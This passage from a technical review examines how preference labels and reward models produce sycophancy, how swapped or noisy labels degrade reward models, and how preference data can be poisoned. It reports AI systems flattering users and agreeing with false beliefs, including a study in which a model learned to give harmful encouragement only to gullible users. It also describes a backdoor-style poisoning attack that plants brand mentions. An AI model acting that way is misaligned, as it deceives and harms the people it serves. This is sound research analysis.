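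People sometimes choose the shorter or less formatted answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much Markdown. These pairs are the most informative for checking a reward model, because a model that favours length or formatting gets every pair wrong. In a random sample of votes, the same bias would often match people's choices and could be mistaken for good judgement.

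## Annotators who favour answers that agree with the user

Unlike bold text, agreement with the user depends on the prompt. An answer that supports rent control agrees with one user and contradicts another. A reward model scores the answer together with the prompt, so it can learn to reward agreement itself. Balancing a dataset between supporters and opponents of rent control would remove a tilt towards either opinion but, as Shapira and colleagues point out, not a tilt towards whatever the user believes.

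Agreement is often correct. A user who says that whales are mammals, for example, should be told they are right. To show that a stated opinion sways annotators, researchers would have to give them the same two answers with the opinion in the prompt and without it. The main studies of labels use a weaker method, taking existing labels and trying to account for the other differences between the answers.

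### Agreement in existing labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choice:

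$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of 23 named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

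With the other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. A 6-point advantage corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the optimal policy's odds of agreeing by 11. But the estimate depends on GPT-4's ratings, and agreeable answers may have appealed to annotators in ways that the 23 features didn't capture.

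This analysis did not separate deserved from undeserved agreement. For three datasets, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and grade each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column below is calculated from their figures and leaves out pairs with equal grades.

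| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins, if grades differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who wrote the prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

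Bhattacharjee and colleagues report the gap between "more" and "less" as a share of all pairs, which is 10.6 points for HH-RLHF and 8.6 for Chatbot Arena. Among pairs whose grades differ, the tilt is nearly the same in both datasets, about 0.36 in log-odds. Community Alignment's 52.5% split is what a 5% tilt would produce between otherwise equal answers.

Much of this preference is harmless. In all three datasets, annotators favoured the more agreeable answer when the user had made a valid factual claim. The datasets differ on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where annotators favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and the standard error at that size is about 7 points, so the two small differences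 are weak evidence of a preference either way.

They conclude that the labels do not support the claim that annotators generally like flattery. That seems right, but if agreement wins mostly where the user is right, a reward model trained on those labels may still learn to reward agreement where the user is wrong. Reward models seem to have overgeneralised from length in the same way.

In personal advice, annotators' preference for agreeable answers seems to concern manner more than substance. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared the chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The chosen answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

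A bias towards agreeing with the user can arise without human annotators. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's open model Gemma labelled answers under a constitution (a written set of principles) that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Reward gaps on 30 to 40% of prompts

Shapira and colleagues tested how public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user. In their prompts, the user either adds a wrong guess to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer to one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it probably can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the mistake. Three reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters,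 then scored the answers.

The three reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of them. This share was similar for all three models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

The different instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. An answer written to support someone is likely to be warmer and less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the positive gaps could therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

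Next, they divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, which was not told to agree or correct. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others. This is partly expected, because the same reward model measures the gap and picks the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted whether agreement would rise or fall in answers written without those instructions.

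A public checkpoint trained with PPO from the same starting model was also more sycophantic than that model. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the checkpoint was not trained for the experiment, and its training reward may not have had the gaps measured in the three reward models. If corrections score higher on most prompts, training against those three models could easily have reduced agreement overall.

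Shapira and colleagues measured the link from reward to selected answers, but they didn't collect or alter any labels. They modelled the link from annotators to reward with theorems about ideal data, so their experiments don't show that biased annotators caused the gaps.

Earlier results from Anthropic suggest that best-of-N can fail to predict the effects of training here. Sharma and colleagues examined Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on the HH-RLHF data. One of their measures was mimicry, in which a user credits a poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the error. Mimicry fell under best-of-N with this reward model but rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two tests started from different models, which may explain the difference. Training also increased Claude 2's tendency to judge an argument more favourably when the user said they liked it.

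### How much preference training adds

Models may already be sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models trained only on example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training.

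Percentages understate changes near the top of the scale. The model Tülu 3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% after, which roughly doubles the odds of agreement. SmolLM3 was already at 91.8% and stayed there. The training labels leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and in all three model families, chosen answers scored higher along that direction than rejected ones.

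The example answers may also carry bias from earlier preference labels, since many came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, their results are evidence against treating annotators as the main source of sycophancy in the models they studied. Preference training more often reduced sycophancy or left it roughly unchanged than increased it.

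### When the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why an annotator might choose an answer that endorses a false belief. The answer may feel kinder, which could appeal even to someone who knows the belief is false, or the annotator may share the belief and think the answer is right. The person who wrote the prompt is much more likely than a stranger to share the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts than when independent annotators label them.

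Changing who labels the answers could have a large effect. Suppose that people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 35% of the time. Labels from prompt authors who hold the belief would give the agreeing answer a reward advantage of 0.85. If independent annotators labelled the answers instead, and only one in five held the belief, they would choose the agreeing answer 42% of the time. Its reward would then be 0.32 lower than the correcting answer's, and training would push towards correction. For a misconception that nearly everyone shares, changing the annotator would make little difference.

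Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. A test would need prompt authors and independent annotators to judge the same pairs of answers, and a separate reward model fitted to each group's labels.

The nearest comparison in existing data is between Chatbot Arena, where prompt authors vote, and HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The overall tilt towards agreeable answers is the same in both. For high-stakes claims, the more agreeable answer led by 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.9 in HH-RLHF, which fits the conjecture, but for low-stakes claims it led by 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and 12.5 in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so these figures can't confirm or refute the conjecture.

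*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI answers in two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had blamed the user, then judged a single AI answer from the user's point of view. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher.

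Having a personal stake did not visibly increase the preference for agreement, which is weak evidence against the conjecture. But the people who read about someone else's dispute had to imagine that it was theirs. If imagining a stake is enough to bias people, telling independent annotators to judge answers "as the user would" could give them some of the author's bias. Developers could test this by changing one line of the instructions.

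Annotators with no stake in a belief can still choose the answer that endorses it, because they find that answer persuasive. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to a user with a misconception, one correcting the user and one agreeing as convincingly as possible. The crowdworkers, who were not the users and could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Using independent annotators instead of the users themselves would not prevent these mistakes.

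People who judge conversations about their own views and work may penalise disagreement more than they reward flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same chatbot. Some discussed policy questions with it, and others had it comment on emails they had written. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy first lower for respect and satisfaction than the other three, but they rated the two versions told to be agreeable no higher than the one with no special instructions.

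That default chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from extra flattery. If the pattern is real, a reward model fitted to these ratings would discourage correcting users but would not necessarily favour extreme agreement over mild agreement.

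Users and outside judges can also disagree about quality when no opinion is involved. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) found that people who had worked with summarisation models rated them differently from third-party annotators. A difference between author and independent labels would therefore support the conjecture only if the author's labels specifically favoured answers that agreed with the author.

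### What the judge is told to value

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a language model to test the effect of changing the labelling instructions. The annotator was an AI judge whose scores served directly as the reward, so no reward model was needed. The experiment shows that instructions alone can change a policy.

The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one prioritising the value and the other its opposite. Although the request did not mention sycophancy, the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

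They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under each set of instructions using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, models trained to satisfy the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposites. Inappropriate agreement was more common in the models trained to satisfy the value for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

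| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge prioritised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The difference was still growing when training stopped, so longer training could have pushed it above 3 points. The 3-point difference is also not typical of grading instructions, because the researchers had looked for values that would produce an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions.

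### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic model followed a change in who supplied the feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

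OpenAI's initial explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

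OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose the main reward scores undeserved agreement 0.2 lower than correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the combined reward gap is

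$$-0.2\,(1-w) + 0.6\,w = 0.8\,w - 0.2$$

Agreement is penalised when w is below 25% and rewarded when w is above 25%. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the weights or reward gaps.

Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. Its A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which may share the new reward's bias towards agreement.

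The incident shows that a model can become noticeably more sycophantic after a developer adds a new feedback channel, and that approval ratings can fail to reveal it. It doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison in which only that signal changed. Memory is another plausible explanation. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini, without any training.

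The case also does not test the conjecture about prompt authors. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but they also rate one answer at a time, and only some users give them. Any of these differences from ordinary comparison labels could have changed the reward.

### User feedback as the only change

The GPT-4o case lacks a controlled comparison, but Meta ran one using a different signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, as about one in a thousand did. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

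| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful, and the model began to end conversations too early. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. With the largest weight, the policy wrote such answers about four times as often as before. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. The experiment shows that a small change in the weight of user feedback can alter a model's personality, but Han and colleagues did not measure agreement with users, so it does not show that the change causes sycophancy.

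In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In political conversations, the trained model learned to agree strongly with users, including those with extreme views.

In a therapy setting, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the prompt described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were 2% of all users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving normally with everyone else. Rewards for harmful encouragement were rare across all users but very common for prompts that described a vulnerable user, and the model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

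## Swapped labels and annotators who do not notice

The biases described so far all favour some feature of an answer. A label can also be wrong because the annotator misclicked or the software recorded the wrong answer as their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when a page shows the answer they rejected as their choice, then measured how swapped labels affect a reward model and the answers it selects.

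### Defending the rejected answer

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the alternative. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between two faces and missed 87% of the secret switches that followed.

Wu adapted this test to preference annotation. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, each worker saw a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and was asked for reasons. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer the worker had rejected.

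Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 switched trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

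Most participants who missed a switch did not clearly adopt the rejected answer. AI raters, with manual checks, judged which answer each written reason described. In 21% of trials, the reason matched the rejected answer now on the page. In 34.5%, it still matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Some participants may also have noticed a switch and said nothing, since nine described it in a closing questionnaire although they had never objected to one.

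The pairs were also hard to judge. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People can easily defend either of two answers that seem about equally good, so they might notice more switches on clearer pairs.

None of these trials changed a label, because participants clicked on their choice before the misleading page appeared, and an ordinary annotation system would have stored that click. The 91% therefore measures how often people overlook an error in front of them, not how often preference datasets contain errors. It suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices would catch few recording errors. Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

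A swapped label could still affect later labels. In earlier experiments with faces, people's altered preferences carried over into their later choices, but nobody has shown this for annotators of AI answers.

AI judges were usually harder to fool. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Removing the judge's earlier reasoning from the conversation significantly raised acceptance in four models, and the rate in DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%.

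### Half the margin, nearly the same accuracy

In the second experiment, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs. At each rate, Wu trained a reward model based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times and one based on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) three times. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

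The average margin is the mean difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in the test pairs. According to a curve fitted to the results, this margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy changed much less. The table gives the smaller model's results.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
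|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

A smaller margin does no harm if every reward shrinks by the same factor. Best-of-N would still select the same answers, and for the optimal policy, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A developer could undo the change by rescaling the rewards. Swapped labels do lasting damage only when they change which answers score higher.

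Accuracy is the better guide to that, but it hides part of the change. With 10% of labels swapped, the model's choice changed on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur if the same model were trained on the same labels with a different random seed. Accuracy also has a limited range. The model trained on clean labels scored about 67% and random guessing would score 50%, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of the model's lead over random guessing.

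Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more swapped labels, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. The two models also differ in architecture and learning rate, and the larger model's margins do not behave like the log-odds of the labels. If a reward model fitted its labels perfectly, random swaps at rate s would shrink every reward difference to at most 1 − 2s of its original size, so the margin would halve at a swap rate of 25% or earlier. The larger model's margin halved at 32.6%.

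The data also contained errors before the swaps. The dataset's creators agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that existing noise was 10 to 15%. That seems low, because if all the disagreement came from independent errors at equal rates, each side would be wrong about 24% of the time. Swapping 16.3% of the labels would then leave about 33% wrong. The existing error rate would be lower if some of the disagreement reflected real differences in preference.

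### What remains when the signal weakens

Random swaps favour neither long answers nor short ones, but they could still make length more important if a reward model loses subtler distinctions first. Wu reports that the correlation between length and reward grows from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.39 when 50% of labels are swapped. However, the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their order.

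The appendix gives the Pearson correlation between length and reward at each swap rate: 0.16 with no swaps, 0.22 at 10% and 20%, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%. This is a single measure, but the rise up to 30% suggests that random error can strengthen an existing bias relative to the rest of the reward without adding any bias of its own.

The rank correlation of 0.39 does not support Wu's stronger statement that a model trained on pure noise orders answers by length, because it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. When half the labels are swapped, they contain no preference for length either, so the correlation must come from chance differences in the sample or from the network itself.

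### Swapping the closest pairs or the clearest

Wu also swapped 30% of labels, selecting them by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both reward models. In the smaller model, the large-margin swaps changed the choice on 23% of test pairs and the small-margin swaps changed it on 40%, which is close to the effect of swapping half of all labels at random.

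A reward model that fit the labels perfectly would give the opposite result. If annotators prefer one answer 55% of the time in close pairs and 95% in clear ones, reversing the labels changes the log-odds from 0.2 to −0.2 in a close pair and from 2.9 to −2.9 in a clear one. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. But the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts a reward model most on labels that contradict its scores, and reversed labels on clear pairs would contradict them most.

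Earlier results are also hard to reconcile with this one. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preference, with their original labels, hurt the reward model, and that flipping labels identified as incorrect improved it. If the pairs with the smallest margins in Wu's data included some whose labels contradicted the scores, swapping those labels should have helped too. Wu's effect appeared in two architectures and is too large to dismiss, but it may depend on how the pairs were ranked. It could also arise if pairs with small margins share some feature, because reversing all their labels would then teach the reward model a consistent wrong rule.

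### The best of 64 answers

In the third experiment, Wu had a Gemma model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the best of N answers, for N from 1 to 64, and the clean reward model scored the picks. When the clean model also picked the answers, best-of-N raised this score by 0.335, equivalent to beating an average answer about 58% of the time. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%.

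Every reward model's score for its own picks kept rising with N, including the model trained with half its labels swapped. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 64 would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A rising score is therefore not evidence of improvement, whether or not the labels are clean.

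The judge was the version of the same reward model trained on clean labels, so the experiment measures how far the other models drifted from it, not how much worse their picks were for people. The clean model's errors and its bias toward length therefore count as quality. With a separate judge, the measured benefit of clean labels might be smaller. Wu also did not train a policy, so the experiment's last step is best-of-N selection.

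### Why 30% can look harmless

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reported in 2024 that reward models hardly suffered until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped, a more reassuring conclusion than Wu's. With 30% flipped, models trained on four datasets kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. By the same measure, Wu's smaller model kept about 93%. The results largely agree, but the conclusions differ because *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* emphasised accuracy and Wu emphasised the margin.

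Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the losses look small. If the peak is 67%, random guessing, which is 50% accurate, still reaches 75% of it. The lowest 2024 figure, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HH-RLHF, could therefore be close to guessing.

Dataset size explains much of the remaining tolerance. When a preference is weak, flipping labels at random at rate s multiplies the average margin in favor of the preferred response by 1 − 2s but leaves the sampling error about the same. The flipped dataset is therefore about as informative as a clean one (1 − 2s)² times its size.

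| Labels flipped at random | Clean labels with the same information, out of 160,800 | Equivalent number of halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103,000 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 58,000 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 26,000 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 6,400 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 1,600 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 0 | – |

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that about 10,000 examples were often enough to do well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A large dataset can still be as informative as more than 10,000 unflipped examples when 30% of its labels are flipped, but not when 40% are. If each halving of the data lowers accuracy by about the same amount, accuracy will fall slowly at first and quickly as the share of flipped labels nears one half.

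A reward model's tolerance for flipped labels also depends on what the labels train it to prefer. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in three datasets, trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on them, and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | None flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
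| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

The curated Skywork data produced the best reward model, but its performance fell by far the most when labels were flipped. This counts against the suggestion in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that better datasets tolerate more noise. An experiment that flips labels only in HH-RLHF may make reward models look more robust than they would be with better data.

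Noise rates are also not always comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones instead of swapping them. A random label is right about half the time, so "75% noise" here means that only about 37% of the labels are wrong. The paper's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench with 25% of the labels random, 72.2% with 75% random, and 53.2% with 100% random.

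### Policies trained on randomly flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, extended the test to trained policies. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model both to produce the correct labels and to judge the results. They corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, and counted how often its answers beat the starting model's.

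Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time. The abstract's warning that 10 more points of noise can reduce the win rate by 30 points therefore applies only to data that are already very noisy.

Gao and colleagues also simulated annotators who made more mistakes on close pairs, and found no significant difference from random flips at the same overall rate. This result seems to contradict Wu's because the two experiments altered the close pairs differently. Gao's simulated annotators labelled the closest pairs almost at random, which removes information, while Wu reversed every label in the group, which adds false information.

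Other policies lost varying amounts when 20% of labels were flipped at random. In experiments by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, DPO's win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not compare the policy with a starting model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.1% with clean labels and 25.1% with 20% flipped. The starting model scored 17.1%, so the flips removed nearly half the gain from training. Clean runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

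In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models on data with flipped labels, then used them to train policies with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 0.727 on a safety benchmark when trained with an ordinary reward model, and 0.745 with one designed to ignore suspect labels. The gain shows that the choice of reward model affected the policy, but the comparison includes no policy trained from unflipped labels, so it does not measure how much the flips lowered the score.

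Researchers can also disagree about how small a performance loss must be for training to count as robust. Two studies trained models on reasoning problems with some wrong answers in the answer key, a kind of label error related to swapped labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the clean result in most settings with up to 30% of the answers wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20 to 30% and concluded that no error rate is safe. Both papers could be describing a small but measurable loss.

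### When the flips follow a pattern

Flips do much more harm when they depend on the answers. Cho and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with DPO, flipping labels either at random or by length so that shorter answers tended to win. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on HH_Golden, a version of the HH data in which the chosen and rejected answers differ more clearly. They chose which pairs to flip with a formula based on features such as the answers' lengths, the predictability of their text, and the gap between their rewards. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the trained policy's implied reward ranks correctly.

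| Labels flipped | Random flips: accuracy (Cho) | Flips by length: accuracy (Cho) | Flips by formula: accuracy (Xu) | Flips by formula: win rate (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 98.9% | 87% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 93.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 83.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 73.3% | 21% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.6% | 27% |

Flipping 10% of labels by length hurt the policy more than flipping 40% at random, removing 11.6 of the 13.3 points by which it had exceeded chance. Higher rates did not consistently lower accuracy further, so some of the drop at 10% may be specific to that training run. The greater damage from length-based flips is consistent with the fact that flips that follow a rule can reverse the majority label among the pairs the rule applies to.

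The accuracies reported by Xu and colleagues show a policy learning such a rule. At every flip rate, accuracy was close to the share of labels left unflipped, which is almost exactly what a policy would score if it had learned the flipped labels as genuine preferences. If 10% of labels had been flipped at random, accuracy should have stayed near 99%, because nine out of ten similar pairs would still have carried the right label.

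The win rate against the starting model fell much faster than accuracy, from 87% to 34% at the first step. The trained policy was now worse than the model it started from, though it still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. Because HH_Golden's chosen and rejected answers are so distinct, the policy may have learned from the flipped pairs to write like the worse answers.

On UltraFeedback the two measures diverged in the other direction. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, but the win rate fell from 67% to 56% and then rose to 64%. A policy's accuracy in ranking existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it writes new ones, and flips that greatly affect one measure on a dataset may not affect the other as much.

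Real label errors are unlikely to be purely random. Pan and colleagues ran a program on public datasets that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect, but only 6% in UltraFeedback. Such programs flag labels that disagree with a model's prediction, so they catch close calls and sincere minority views as well as mistakes. The flip experiments suggest that a pattern in the errors matters more than their number, but the flagged share does not show whether there is one.

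A very high disagreement rate can show that labeling errors are not random. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's labels on two simulated robot-hand tasks contradicted the intended reward in 55% and 60% of cases. The paper describes this as noise and tests its method by adding random errors to labels for other tasks. But annotators who guessed every time would be wrong only half the time on average. Unless the excess is due to chance in a small sample, these people were judging by something other than the intended reward, as many people did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game.

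## Preference labels altered on purpose

Researchers usually run poisoning experiments to study attacks, but the results are also dose-response data, because they know how many labels they altered and in which direction. The best-known figures date from 2023 and 2024, from models now several generations old. Some also depend on conditions that no annotation interface could create.

### New pairs that mention a product

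In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new pairs without changing the existing labels. In most of the new pairs, the winning answer mentioned a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%), and 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes (1%).

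Each test pair matched an answer containing a planted mention with the answer people had originally preferred. On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on clean data scored the answer with the mention higher in 30.5% of pairs when the mention was favourable and in 13.9% when it was unfavourable. Poisoning raised these figures to 95.2% and 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8%, so a standard test would not have detected the poisoning.

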